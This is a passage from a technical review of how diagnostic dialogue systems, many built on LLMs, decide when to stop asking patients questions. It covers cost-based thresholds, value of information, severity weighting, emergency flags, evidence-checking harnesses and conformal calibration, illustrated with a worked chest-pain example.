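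A stopping rule could use the same signals, such as by continuing when the probabilities have just shifted sharply, even if the top-1 probability is high. It would need some changes for live dialogue, because one input was the fraction of the case's evidence already revealed, which a system can't calculate while questioning a patient because the total isn't yet known.

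## What a wrong stop costs, and when another question is worth asking

None of the three rules (the turn limit, the probability threshold and the gap threshold) depends on which diseases are on the list. In the chest-pain example, MedClarify's gap test ends the dialogue after the second answer, when reflux has a probability of 94.4% and acute coronary syndrome 2.0%. If that 2.0% belonged to a bruised rib, all three tests would give the same result. Mistaking a bruised rib for reflux does very little harm. But about one in 50 patients with these answers has acute coronary syndrome, a sudden drop in blood flow to the heart, and might go home with antacids.

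Suppose the system asks one more question, "Does it come on with exertion?" The chances of a yes are again invented:

| | Reflux | Muscle strain | Acute coronary syndrome | Pulmonary embolism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second "yes" | 94.4% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Chance of "yes" to "Does it come on with exertion?" | 5% | 20% | 70% | 20% |
| After a third "yes" | 69.0% | 8.9% | 20.7% | 1.5% |
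| After a "no" | 96.3% | 2.6% | 0.65% | 0.4% |

The patient has a 6.8% chance of saying yes to this question. A yes would make acute coronary syndrome ten times as likely, which should change what the patient does next. By the measures most systems use, though, the question is hardly worth asking, because reflux remains the most likely diagnosis either way and the expected information gain is only about 0.05 bits, compared with 0.36 for the first question.

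### Thresholds that come from costs

In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease from the risks and benefits of the treatment and the accuracy and risks of the test. Below the lower one, the testing threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the test-treatment threshold, the physician should treat without testing. A test is worthwhile only between the two, because outside that range its result would not change the decision.

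In the chest-pain example, the "treatment" is an urgent referral and the "test" is the question about exertion. Suppose an urgent referral carries a loss of 1, whether or not the patient needs it, and an unreferred acute coronary syndrome carries a loss of 30. These units can stand for any mixture of harm, money and inconvenience. If the probability of acute coronary syndrome is p, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 30 × p. Referral is better when this exceeds 1, that is, when p is above 1/30, or about 3.3%.

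*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that a question of known accuracy splits this single threshold into two. A yes to the exertion question is about 12.6 times as likely from a patient with acute coronary syndrome as from one without it, and a no is about 0.32 times as likely. Dividing the odds at the referral threshold, 1 to 29, by each of these likelihood ratios gives the two new thresholds, probabilities of about 0.27% and 9.8%. Below 0.27%, even a yes would leave the patient under the referral threshold, and above 9.8%, even a no would leave the patient over it. The answer can change the decision at 2.0% because that probability lies between the two.

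### The value of the exertion question

The *value of information* of a question is the amount by which the answer should, on average, reduce the expected loss. For the exertion question, the calculation goes like this:

- If the system stops now, it doesn't refer the patient, because 2.0% is below 3.3%. The expected loss is 0.0202 × 30, or about 0.61.
- If it asks and the patient says yes, it refers the patient at a cost of 1. This happens 6.8% of the time and adds about 0.07.
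- If it asks and the patient says no, it doesn't refer, and the remaining 0.65% risk costs 0.0065 × 30, or about 0.20. This happens 93.2% of the time and adds about 0.18.

Asking therefore has an expected loss of about 0.25, so the question is worth 0.61 − 0.25 = 0.36. The system should ask it if answering burdens the patient less than about a third as much as an urgent referral, which is surely true of most yes-or-no questions. If a missed pulmonary embolism were also assigned a loss of 30, the question's value would rise slightly, to 0.39.

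By the same reasoning, a question that can't change the decision has no value, however much it widens the confidence gap. Another question about heartburn might raise the probability of reflux to 98%, but if the probability of acute coronary syndrome stays below 3.3% whatever the patient answers, the system's decision will be the same.

This calculation looks only one question ahead, which can make it stop too soon. Suppose a dangerous disease has a probability of 0.5%, and each of two questions would multiply its odds by 5 if the patient said yes. One yes raises the probability to 2.5%, still below the threshold, so neither question has any value by itself. But two yeses raise it to 11%. The solution is to plan several questions ahead, working backwards from the last possible decision. This takes much more computation, because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every question.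 *Safe to Stop?* (Wu and Rus, 2026) describes recent work by Foo and Chang that treats staged clinical prediction this way.

### How far the answer depends on the assumed costs

The figure of 30 is a guess, so we vary it here while keeping the cost of a referral at 1.

| Cost of an unreferred acute coronary syndrome | Best decision without the question | Expected loss if the system stops | Expected loss if it asks | Value of the question |
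|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No referral | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 10 | No referral | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 30 | No referral | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 50 | Referral | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 100 | Referral | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 200 | Referral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

As the cost of missing the disease increases, the value of asking another question rises and then falls. It is highest when the cost is about 49, where referring the patient and sending them home would be equally good choices without another answer. At 200, the cost is so high that the system should refer the patient whatever the answer, so asking only wastes time. A higher cost of error can therefore be a reason to stop and act rather than ask more questions.

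Doctors' decisions give some idea of a realistic threshold. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) showed 200 clinicians online descriptions of patients and randomly varied the stated probability of disease. The clinicians chose whether to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For acute coronary syndrome, American physicians switched from ruling it out to testing at a probability of 3.8%, and Swiss physicians at 0.7%.

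If an urgent referral counts as the test, these thresholds imply cost ratios of about 26 and 143. The exertion question is then worth 0.30 at the American threshold and 0.06 at the Swiss one. At the American threshold, the system would send the patient home unless the answer was yes. At the Swiss threshold, it would refer the patient unless the answer was no, which would put the probability just below 0.7%. The difference between the two countries could be due to chance (p = 0.107), but it shows how much a plausible change in costs can affect both the question's value and the decision to refer.

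The consequences of a referral also vary, and an unnecessary one can do more harm than wasting a patient's time. *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* (Winkler, Gerlach and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with nine German primary care physicians about 26 of their patients. It identifies 11 factors that shifted a physician's referral threshold, including the distance to a cardiologist and the physician's own past cases. One physician had become much quicker to refer after a nurse with back pain turned out to be having a heart attack and died. Another had become more reluctant after an 82-year-old patient had bypass surgery, developed heart failure and a severe infection, and died six months later.

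Winkler and colleagues also cite a 3.6% rate of acute coronary syndrome among primary care patients with chest pain. With a threshold of 3.3%, the average patient would get an urgent referral before answering any questions. Much of the benefit of questioning would then come from finding the patients who can safely stay at home.

### Testing the idea on language models

*Value of Information* compares this approach with confidence thresholds, using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the medical task, the LLM had to identify one of 15 diseases by asking yes-or-no questions, with cases taken from real doctor-patient chats. The LLM earned 10 points for a correct diagnosis and lost a fraction of a point for each question.

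At each turn, the LLM wrote five possible questions, predicted how patients with each disease would answer them, and estimated how those answers would change the probability of each disease. The system subtracted each question's cost from its value and asked the question with the highest result, or gave a diagnosis if no question was worth its cost. The confidence thresholds applied to the LLM's stated confidence.

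| Rule | GPT-4.1: questions | Accuracy | Gemini 2.5 Flash: questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 0.50 | 2.5 | 31% | 5.1 | 27% |
| Confidence of 0.70 | 4.6 | 60% | 6.1 | 31% |
| Confidence of 0.90 | 6.5 | 65% | 9.3 | 30% |
| Always ten questions | 10 | 78% | 10 | 30% |
| Value of information, 0.05 points per question | 8.0 | 78% | 7.0 | 50% |

With GPT-4.1, the value-of-information rule matched the accuracy of always asking ten questions while asking two fewer. It was more accurate than the confidence thresholds partly because it asked more questions, and a threshold above 0.90 might have narrowed the gap. With Gemini, it was far more accurate than the 0.90 threshold and asked fewer questions. Better stopping can't fully explain that result, because asking ten questions without the value-of-information calculation gave only 30% accuracy. The calculation also chose which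 question to ask, so the experiment tests question choice and stopping together.

In one printed case, a patient had abdominal pain and changes in bowel movements. After nine questions the LLM was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome, so the confidence threshold would have ended the dialogue with a wrong diagnosis. But the estimated value of another question was 0.70 points, 14 times the penalty for asking it, so the system continued. By the thirteenth question, its leading diagnosis was constipation, which was correct.

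The approach did worse when the penalty for each question was larger. The researchers varied this penalty for Gemini and scored the medical task together with a game of guessing animals, where a right answer earned 1 point. At 0.05 points per question, the rule beat the best tuned alternative by 1.36 points. At 0.10 it lost by 0.90, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. With correct probabilities, a system that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the penalty can't do worse, on average, than one that never asks, so the LLM's estimates of that gain must have been too high. The published scores are also consistent with a mix of ten animal games for every diagnosis, so they are weak evidence about medicine, where the models were less well calibrated.

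A more basic problem with letting an LLM estimate the value of a question is that it may use the answer incorrectly. The theory that information never hurts on average assumes correct use. Wu and Rus tested a 7-billion-parameter model on records of emergency patients with abdominal pain and made it keep requesting tests. Its error rate rose from 28.3% with the history alone to 34.3% after the full set of tests. For that model, the later tests had a negative value even before counting their cost. A designer should measure how much extra answers improve a system's decisions before trusting the system's own estimate of a question's value.

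### Giving dangerous diseases more weight

*Value of Information* gives every correct diagnosis the same 10 points, so its system is more careful in medicine than in a guessing game, but no more careful about a heart attack than about constipation. *Beyond Information Seeking* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses penalties that vary by disease. The penalty is 1 for missing the mildest disease in its set, 3 for missing the most severe, and 0.5 for abstaining. Questioning ends when a diagnosis has the lowest expected loss of any option and that loss is at most 0.20, or after 15 questions.

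Two versions of a small LLM, Qwen3-4B, were trained to choose questions for patients with one of nine similar diseases from DDXPlus. One version learned to pick the question with the largest expected information gain, and the other learned to pick the question that most reduced the expected loss. Both used the same stopping rule.

| | Accuracy | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on information gain | 91.2% | 6.45% |
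| Trained on expected loss | 93.2% | 4.55% |

The second version asked only 0.14 more questions per patient than the first, which asked about two. A further comparison suggests that the severity weights were responsible for the improvement. In one of the three training runs, a version that weighted all errors equally missed 6.9% of severe cases, compared with 4.35% for the version with severity weights. The question that reduced uncertainty most usually also reduced the expected loss most, but the two questions differed in 11.4% of 2,000 partly completed cases.

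When Li and colleagues switched off the stopping rule and allowed only one question, the severity-weighted version missed 38.5% of severe cases, compared with 37.0% for the other version. With 15 questions, it missed 3.9%, compared with 4.5%, at almost the same accuracy. The patients were synthetic, and in one of the three training runs the reduction in missed severe cases could have been due to chance.

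Both versions stopped by the same rule, so the study doesn't test whether severity-weighted stopping is better than a probability threshold. Adding severity to a stopping rule does little for safety if the weights are too low. Take the chest-pain patient after two answers, with the top weight of 3 for acute coronary syndrome and pulmonary embolism and 1 for muscle strain. The expected loss of diagnosing reflux is 0.11, so the rule would stop there, as the gap test does. With a weight of 30 for each of the two dangerous diseases, the loss would be 0.79 and the questioning would continue.

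### Questions that cost patients time and patience

Every question also delays treatment, tires the patient and gives them another chance to leave. The best evidence on leaving comes from *Utilization of Self-Diagnosis Health Chatbots in Real-World Settings*, a study of 47,684 consultations with DoctorBot, a Chinese symptom-checking chatbot, between September 2018 and March 2019. Users abandoned 35.6% of these consultations before receiving a diagnosis. More than half of those who left did so within the first five rounds, which is about a fifth of all consultations.

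Users seem more likely to leave at some types of question than others. Among conversations that included questions about symptoms, 20.2% ended at one of them. The figure was 14.7% for requests to answer again and similar linking messages, and 4.3% for questions about medical history. One user with a headache left when the chatbot tried to ask a follow-up after asking about fever, vomiting, a stuffy nose, cough and chest tightness. However, the chatbot also asked more questions about symptoms, which gave users more opportunities to leave at one.

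These figures don't show that long interviews drive people away. The exit rate was highest after the first round and much lower after the fifth, probably because those who stayed were more motivated. In a sample of 3,000 completed consultations, 8% of users weren't patients but were playing with the chatbot, sending replies such as "I miss you". But users tended to rate consultations negatively if they lasted more than two minutes. People with real complaints averaged about 12 seconds per round, so two minutes is only about ten rounds. MoBayes asks at least 12 questions, so it might lose many users before it could tell them anything.

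A patient leaving early does the most harm when the system already has reason to act. If the chest-pain patient says yes to the exertion question, the probability of acute coronary syndrome is 20.7%. The loss is 1 if the system refers the patient now, and the expected loss is 6.2 if the patient leaves without advice, a difference of 5.2. If there is a 5% chance that the patient leaves when asked another question, that risk alone adds 0.05 × 5.2, or 0.26, to the expected loss. Leaving before the exertion question would have done much less harm, because the system was going to send the patient home anyway.

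There is much less evidence on delay in real emergencies. A few more 12-second rounds would rarely matter by themselves, but a patient who trusts the chatbot may wait for it to finish before calling an ambulance. Brodeur and colleagues report that a physician watched all 100 conversations in the AMIE clinic trial and never had to stop one for safety, but the trial screened out emergencies.

### Emergency rules that override the stopping rule

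Designers can handle urgent cases with a separate rule that checks for danger signs and can end the questioning at any turn. The symptom-checker company Infermedica provides a field for this, `has_emergency_evidence`, which is true when the patient's reported evidence appears serious enough for an emergency department. The field is separate from `should_stop`, the company's recommendation to end the interview, so an app may receive an emergency flag while the software still recommends more questions.

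Infermedica's documentation allows an app to finish at this point if the case is urgent enough and the patient needs quick treatment, but it recommends continuing until `should_stop` is true, which makes the list of conditions and the urgency level more accurate. The urgency can still rise after the flag appears, from "emergency" to "emergency_ambulance". Infermedica also grades individual observations on a scale with these two levels at the top and "serious" below them.

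This advice makes sense if the remaining questions take seconds and the patient stays to answer them. Without those questions, someone who should call an ambulance may try to drive to hospital. But continuing to ask questions can do serious harm if the patient gives up before seeing any advice. An app can avoid most of this risk by showing the emergency advice as soon as the flag appears and asking the remaining questions afterwards.

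Unlike a probability threshold, an emergency rule based on reported symptoms can work when the confidence scores are wrong or the true disease isn't on the list of possible diseases. But a very sensitive rule leads to many unnecessary emergency visits, as in the Brazilian app Einstein Conecta.

A rule of this kind also depends on what patients report. *MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, underestimated the urgency of up to 52% of emergencies. Its recommendations also shifted when patients played down their symptoms. The system therefore has to ask about danger signs directly and early, because many patients won't mention them and some will leave the conversation early.

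### A headache that can cause blindness

MTDiag, a dataset for testing diagnostic conversations, grades errors by the harm they could do. Chouayfati and colleagues illustrate this with two conversations that start from the same complaint, a headache lasting about three weeks. The patient has giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that, if untreated, can cause permanent blindness in both eyes.

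In one conversation, the system asks about a tender scalp, jaw pain when chewing and changes in vision. The patient confirms them, and the system makes the correct diagnosis. In the other, it asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and diagnoses a tension headache. A stopping rule based on confidence could easily allow the system to stop at this diagnosis, since each answer about stress or screens might make a tension headache look more likely. But none of those questions could have revealed the dangerous alternative, so they did almost nothing to show whether the patient needed urgent care.

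MTDiag has three tiers of harm:

| Tier | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| 1: direct harm | Recommending a treatment that is unsafe for the patient's actual disease |
| 2: delay of care | Diagnosing a minor condition when the patient has a time-sensitive emergency |
| 3: instructional failure | Leaving out critical advice |

The tension-headache diagnosis is a Tier 2 error. Ordinary accuracy would count it the same as mistaking a tension headache for a migraine. But the tiers describe kinds of error rather than amounts of harm. Blindness from a Tier 2 delay could be far worse than a mild Tier 1 drug reaction, so a designer can't use the tiers directly as the losses in an expected-loss calculation.

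The dataset also has a measure of premature closure. A diagnosis counts as premature if the system hasn't asked about enough of the disease's symptoms, with common symptoms counting for more than rare ones. Chouayfati and colleagues leave the required amount adjustable because medicine has no established figure for it. They haven't yet compared models on the dataset. The dataset would also be a limited test of emergency rules, because they removed hospital patients who arrived by ambulance, needed immediate resuscitation or had very severe pain, reasoning that such people are unlikely to consult a chatbot.

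### When a doctor should stop asking sooner

*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (Masuda, Yatsushiro and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between urgent and less urgent cases in its scoring. Eighteen models played the doctor in ten cases of stroke and related conditions. A neurosurgeon played the patient, gave the models the results of the tests they requested and scored them against criteria set in advance. The models could ask up to 20 questions, one item at a time, before moving on to tests and treatment. The prompt instructed them to finish the history promptly if the patient needed immediate treatment to survive or might need t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that has to be given quickly. If they suspected a stroke without an immediate threat to life, they were to complete the history.

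Masuda and colleagues classed eight cases as non-emergency, although these included bleeding around the brain. In those cases, models that asked more questions tended to score higher for history-taking, with a correlation of 0.65 across 16 models. Asking many questions didn't guarantee a high score, though. Qwen3-Max used all 20 questions and scored 61.0%, and Kimi K2.6 asked 16.5 on average and scored 52.5%. The correlation compares different models, so it doesn't show that any one of them would have improved by asking more. Collecting more of the history also naturally raises a history-taking score.

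The two emergency cases show that a model that stops asking questions early must still check that the treatment is safe. Across all ten cases, the models made 17 mistakes that could have threatened the patient's life, nine of them in the case of a man who had just had a stroke and needed t-PA. Five models proposed the drug without first checking his blood tests or blood sugar. Four used the Western dose instead of the lower Japanese one. In the other emergency, a brain haemorrhage, two models proposed surgery before making sure the patient could breathe.

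Only Claude Fable 5, with 87.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7, with 80.3%, met the benchmark's safety standard of at least 80% overall and no life-threatening mistakes. Each model attempted each case once, and one neurosurgeon both played the patient and marked the answers, knowing which model was which. The published scores don't include a separate measure of how well the models judged when to stop asking questions in the two emergencies. The benchmark does make clear that a single minimum number of questions would suit neither kind of patient. Requiring 12 questions first could delay t-PA for the man with the stroke, while stopping after the first few alarming answers could miss details that the other patients' doctors would need.

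## Checks that can hold back or withhold a diagnosis

A high top-1 probability doesn't show which answers produced it, or whether any of them excludes the alternatives. Some systems therefore test the evidence for the leading diagnosis before releasing it. If the evidence is insufficient, the system gathers more, and if there is no more to gather, it can withhold the diagnosis.

### A second look at the evidence

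Feng and colleagues built such a check, EVD-Harness, after their MedEVM benchmark had shown how badly LLMs time their answers. The LLM itself stays the same. The program around it repeats these steps whenever a new observation arrives:

1. The program adds the observation to a complete record of the evidence.
2. It retrieves reference pages on diseases that are easy to confuse, including the findings that tell them apart. An LLM compiled these pages beforehand from published case reports, leaving out the sources of the test cases.
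3. The LLM reads the record and the pages, then proposes a diagnosis or waits.
4. If it proposes one, the same LLM reviews the proposal in a separate conversation. The reviewer explains which findings favour the diagnosis over its rivals, names any missing information that could change the choice, and quotes the record in support.
5. The program checks that each quotation matches the record exactly. The reviewer gets one chance to correct a faulty one.
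6. The program releases the diagnosis if the reviewer accepts it, names no remaining gap and has quoted correctly. Otherwise it waits for the next observation.

The quotation check can catch an invented finding, but not a real finding that the reviewer misinterprets. For the chest-pain patient, a reviewer could correctly quote the burning after meals. A good reviewer would still reject the diagnosis of reflux, because neither answer rules out acute coronary syndrome. They would also identify pain on exertion as the missing information.

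The table gives results without and with EVD-Harness, as percentages of cases. Wrong diagnoses are the cases left after subtracting the correct and unanswered ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Answered early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 61 → 76 | 36 → 22 | 3 → 2 | 50 → 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 43 → 68 | 18 → 30 | 39 → 1 | 22 → 18 |
| Qwen3 32B | 51 → 63 | 33 → 31 | 16 → 6 | 36 → 14 |
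| Kimi K2.6 | 60 → 78 | 34 → 19 | 5 → 3 | 50 → 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34 → 85 | 6 → 6 | 60 → 8 | 11 → 11 |

All five models became more accurate with the harness, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained mainly by answering more often. The share of cases it answered rose from 40% to 92%, and its accuracy on those cases rose from 85% to 93%. Even if that accuracy had stayed at 85%, the extra answers would have produced about 44 points of the 51-point gain in overall accuracy.

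DeepSeek V4 Flash improved only because it answered more often. Its accuracy on the cases it answered fell slightly, from 71% to 69%. The benchmark counts an unanswered case as an error, so this appears as a large improvement. In a clinic that sends undiagnosed patients to a doctor, the change might make things worse, because the share of patients with a wrong diagnosis rose from 18% to 30%.

Kimi K2.6's fall in early answers disappears if the starting point is its 17% from the main MedEVM test.

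The harness made the models more consistent. Reordering the same evidence changed 1% to 5% of outcomes with the harness, compared with 29% to 45% without it.

### What each part contributed

Feng and colleagues ran tests on 200 cases with the reference pages, the reviewer or both removed. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of cases answered early.

| Model | Full harness | No reviewer | No reference pages | Neither |
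|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 75.5% / 15% | 72% / 19.5% | 63% / 47% | 57.5% / 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 68.5% / 18% | 65% / 24% | 54% / 63% | 43% / 71% |
| Qwen3 32B | 63% / 14.5% | 58.5% / 23% | 50.5% / 39.5% | 46.5% / 50.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78% / 20.5% | 74% / 27% | 66% / 46.5% | 60% / 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.5% / 15% | 77.5% / 18% | 77.5% / 9% | 75% / 28.5% |

For every model except Claude, removing the pages hurt performance more than removing the reviewer. Without the pages, the reviewer still approved many early answers, perhaps because it is the same LLM as the proposer and has the same gaps in knowledge.

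Part of the benefit may come from having more to read. Qwen3.8 27B gave an early, wrong answer in 26% of cases when it had no pages, and in 12.5% when it had random pages instead of relevant ones. Accuracy rose by only one point, so the random pages seem to have made the model wait without helping it find the right diagnosis.

On these 200 cases, Claude's accuracy was 37.5% with the original procedure and 75% in the harness without the pages or the reviewer, so most of its improvement came from other changes. One change was to show the LLM only its last two actions instead of the whole history. This alone cut Claude's unanswered cases from 56% to 36%, so seeing a long record of its own waiting may have led it to keep waiting. The other four models did slightly worse in this version of the harness than with the original procedure, so their gains do depend on the pages and the reviewer.

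A live dialogue would be harder, because the system would have to turn the gap the reviewer identified into a question the patient can answer.

### Looking for a reason to be wrong

*MedKGI* uses a check that doesn't need accurate probabilities. This suits the system because its probabilities are crude, and a threshold of 0.95 on them would mean very little. It sets a disease's starting probability by using a language model to measure how close the disease's name is in meaning to the patient's symptoms. It then treats all the listed symptoms of a disease as equally likely, however common or rare they are.

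The system instead relies on its stagnation test. Once the set of candidate diagnoses stops changing, the LLM looks for refuting evidence. If it finds none, it gives its final diagnosis, and it must give one after 20 turns.

The set of possible diagnoses can stay the same while the evidence is still changing. The chest-pain patient's four possible causes stay on the list throughout, even as the probability of reflux rises from 50% to 94%. The rule's search for refuting evidence is more useful, because it could lead to the question about exertion, which a system that ranks questions by information gain might never ask. But an LLM that favors reflux too strongly may also fail to identify anything that would count against it.

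With the small model Qwen3-8B, *MedKGI* correctly diagnosed 69.8% of simulated MedQA patients in an average of 9.1 rounds, compared with 59.4% in 11.3 rounds for a plain LLM dialogue. With Llama 3.1 8B, the lead was only 3.8 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a test of 106 patients, so that lead would be about four patients.

The experiments don't show how much the stagnation rule contributed, because the team never tested the system without it. When the system chose its questions at random, accuracy fell to 31.1% and the dialogues lasted 19.3 rounds, close to the limit. The rule can't have ended many of those dialogues early, so the full system's choice of questions probably does much to shorten its dialogues.

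### Waiting for a stable ranking

A system can also require the order of the leading diagnoses to settle. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Iterative Reasoning for the Diagnosis of Diffuse Cystic Lung Diseases*, combine this with a test of the evidence. Their system reads CT scans and holds no dialogue, but a questioning system could use a similar rule. It chooses among four rare diseases that cause cysts in the lungs. In each round it examines up to four more slices of the scan, looks up evidence for and against the two leading diagnoses, and ranks the four again. It accepts the leader if all of these conditions hold:

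- A finding on the patient's own scan supports the leader.
- The system has found evidence against the leader, or evidence for or against the runner-up.
- The evidence doesn't conflict. A conflict means that some evidence counts against the leader, while the runner-up has support and nothing against it.
- The top two diagnoses are the same, and in the same order, as in the previous assessment.

After two rounds, the system reports its leading diagnosis even if it hasn't met the conditions, but labels it uncertain.

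The second condition is meant to make the system consider an alternative, but evidence against the leading diagnosis is enough to meet it, even if the system has learned nothing about the runner-up. The rule also leaves out every diagnosis below second place. Acute coronary syndrome is third on the chest-pain patient's list, behind muscle strain, so a dialogue system with this rule could accept reflux without asking anything about the heart. A stable ranking is also weak evidence when one LLM produces every assessment, because the LLM may repeat its mistake.

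The system correctly diagnosed 90% of 80 patients from a second hospital when it used GPT-5.6 Sol. The size of the improvement is unclear because the paper gives two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol working alone on these patients, 46% and 81%. The 90% also includes both accepted and uncertain diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether the accepted ones were more reliable.

*DoC* (2026) describes a dialogue system that learns when to commit to a diagnosis and when to defer. Its training rewards timely commitment, an accurate first diagnosis and stability afterwards. On two sets of dialogues, it had the lowest overall error rate after committing. Stability is a sensible training goal, since a diagnosis that two more answers would overturn came too early. But stability can't be checked during a live dialogue, because a system that has stopped asking questions doesn't get those answers.

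### Setting a threshold from past cases

*Conformal calibration* sets the threshold based on how the system performed on past patients, instead of assuming its probabilities are accurate. It produces a list of diagnoses, and the designer chooses how often the list should include the correct one.

Suppose a clinic has 99 past patients with known diagnoses and wants the system's list of possible diagnoses to include the correct one for 90% of new patients. The clinic runs the system on the 99 past patients and records the probability assigned to each patient's true diagnosis. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 90th. If that is 0.04, the list for a new patient includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.04. In general, with n past patients and a tolerated error rate α, the clinic takes the value in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.

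The reasoning depends only on rank. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, the probability assigned to that patient's true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It falls in the first 90 places 90% of the time, and in those cases the correct diagnosis is on the list.

This works even if the LLM is badly overconfident, but the lists get longer. If the LLM gave the true diagnosis a probability of only 0.001 for many past patients, the threshold might fall to 0.001, and the list would have to include almost every candidate diagnosis.

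A stopping rule could end the questioning when only one diagnosis is left on the list. With a threshold of 0.04, the chest-pain patient's list has three diagnoses after the first answer and only reflux after the second. Acute coronary syndrome is dropped because its probability, 2%, is below the threshold. The conformal guarantee doesn't distinguish between dropping a dangerous disease and dropping any other, so conformal calibration doesn't replace a separate rule for dangerous diseases.

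### A separate threshold for each turn

Checking the list at every turn raises the chance of at least one error, just as repeated threshold checks raise the chance of a false crossing. If each of ten checks has an error rate of at most 1%, the chance of any error is at most 10%, whether or not the errors are independent. But this makes the early lists long, and the clinic needs at least 99 past cases to set a threshold that strict.

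In *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divide the tolerated error unevenly between turns. They tested the method on general-knowledge questions, where the LLM gathers information by searching Wikipedia instead of asking a patient. At each of up to three turns, the LLM writes 15 answers, and the program groups those with the same meaning. Confidence is higher when more of the answers agree.

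The threshold for each turn comes from past questions for which the correct answer hadn't yet appeared among the samples. The team sets it so that only a limited share of these questions would end there. A search over 300 other questions decides how much of the total error each turn may use. (The paper is inconsistent about the stopping score, which is the spread of all the answers in one passage and the size of the largest group in another.)

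When the program stops, it lists every answer whose group was large enough on at least one turn. If it reaches the last turn without stopping, it adds "Can't Answer" to the list.

The lists met the chosen guarantee for nearly all datasets and error rates, but the number of turns saved varied. With Qwen3.5 9B, the average fell from 3 turns to 1.8 on one dataset and to between 2.5 and 2.7 on the others. GPT-4o mini used all three turns for every question on one dataset. The lists ranged from about two answers on the easiest dataset to 43 for Qwen3.5 9B on the hardest, which is too many to help a clinician much, even if the correct diagnosis is probably among them.

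### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is weaker than a 90% chance that the list contains the correct answer, because Zhou and colleagues also count a list as correct if the LLM never produced the right answer and the list includes "Can't Answer". A system that never suggests shingles could therefore meet its target for patients with shingles by adding "Can't Answer" each time.

The "Can't Answer" label also differs from abstention in MoBayes because it can appear alongside several diagnoses. A list of reflux, muscle strain and "Can't Answer" satisfies the guarantee, but the clinic would still need a rule for acting on it, such as referring every patient whose list includes the label.

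Zhou and colleagues note that the guarantee holds on average but may fail for particular groups. Suppose the list contains the correct diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases and 45% of those with rare ones. If one patient in ten has a rare disease, the average is 90% and the system meets its target. At a specialist clinic where three in ten have a rare disease, the same system would reach only 80%. The old threshold could also be wrong if the LLM is replaced, the questions change or patients give vaguer answers.

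If the population keeps changing, the system can adjust its thresholds after each case. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, change the threshold by

η × (E − ε)

where E is 1 if the list made an error and 0 if it didn't, ε is the tolerated error rate, and η controls the size of each adjustment. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.1, an error loosens the threshold by 0.095 and a success tightens it by 0.005, so one error in 20 cases leaves it where it started. This needs no assumption about which patients arrive. With these settings, the average error rate is guaranteed to be at most 6.1% after 1,000 cases, but only 16% after 100.

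The method needs the true diagnosis after every case. A clinic may not learn it for weeks, and may never learn it for patients who don't return. *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* calibrates the expected loss from committing to a diagnosis, which is closer to what a clinic needs than a list that treats all omissions alike.

### What to hand to a clinician

A system that abstains has still collected information, and a clinician who gets only "no diagnosis" has to start again. A useful handover includes the differential, the answers behind it, the questions that remain and the reason the questioning ended. For the chest-pain patient, it might look like this:

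| Part of the handover | Example |
|---|---|
| Differential | Reflux 94%, muscle strain 3%, acute coronary syndrome 2%, pulmonary embolism 0.5% (not calibrated for this clinic) |
| Answers | Burning after meals: yes. Worse lying down: yes |
| Unresolved question | Does the pain come on with exertion? Not asked. A yes would raise acute coronary syndrome to about 21% |
| Reason for ending | The turn limit was reached before any answer could rule out acute coronary syndrome |

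"Not asked" matters because a clinician could easily assume that a patient lacks a symptom nobody asked about. Li and colleagues make the same distinction for scans, between a feature nobody has assessed and one looked for but not found. Existing systems already produce much of this information. *MedKGI* keeps a structured record of symptoms and examinations, and the reviewer in EVD-Harness identifies what is still missing.

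The reason the dialogue ended affects what the clinician should do next. If it reached the turn limit, a few more questions may be enough. If the differential had stopped changing, an examination or laboratory test is more likely to help. If the findings fit none of the candidates, the clinician should consider diagnoses outside the list. If the patient stopped replying, someone may need to call them.

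The list can also mislead the person who receives it. Noorani and colleagues had 50 people estimate the number of shapes in a picture with help from an AI. Each person gave a range of three numbers, saw the AI's list and could then revise the range. In one version, people whose first range included the correct number dropped it 5.1% of the time when the AI's list included it and 35.3% of the time when the list omitted it. Difficult pictures may explain part of this difference, since they would confuse both the person and the AI. Clinicians may also resist a bad list better than people counting shapes. Still, a clinic could ask clinicians to note their first impression before they open the differential.

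### Delay and workload

Checks take time and money. In the lung study, GPT-5.6 Sol took 8 seconds and cost 1.4 cents per patient when it answered directly, compared with 50 seconds and 18 cents with the full system. If a dialogue system spent an extra 42 seconds on every turn, ten turns would take seven minutes longer, and users of the DoctorBot chatbot tended to be dissatisfied after two minutes. A designer can avoid most of the delay by running the check only when the system is ready to commit to a diagnosis.

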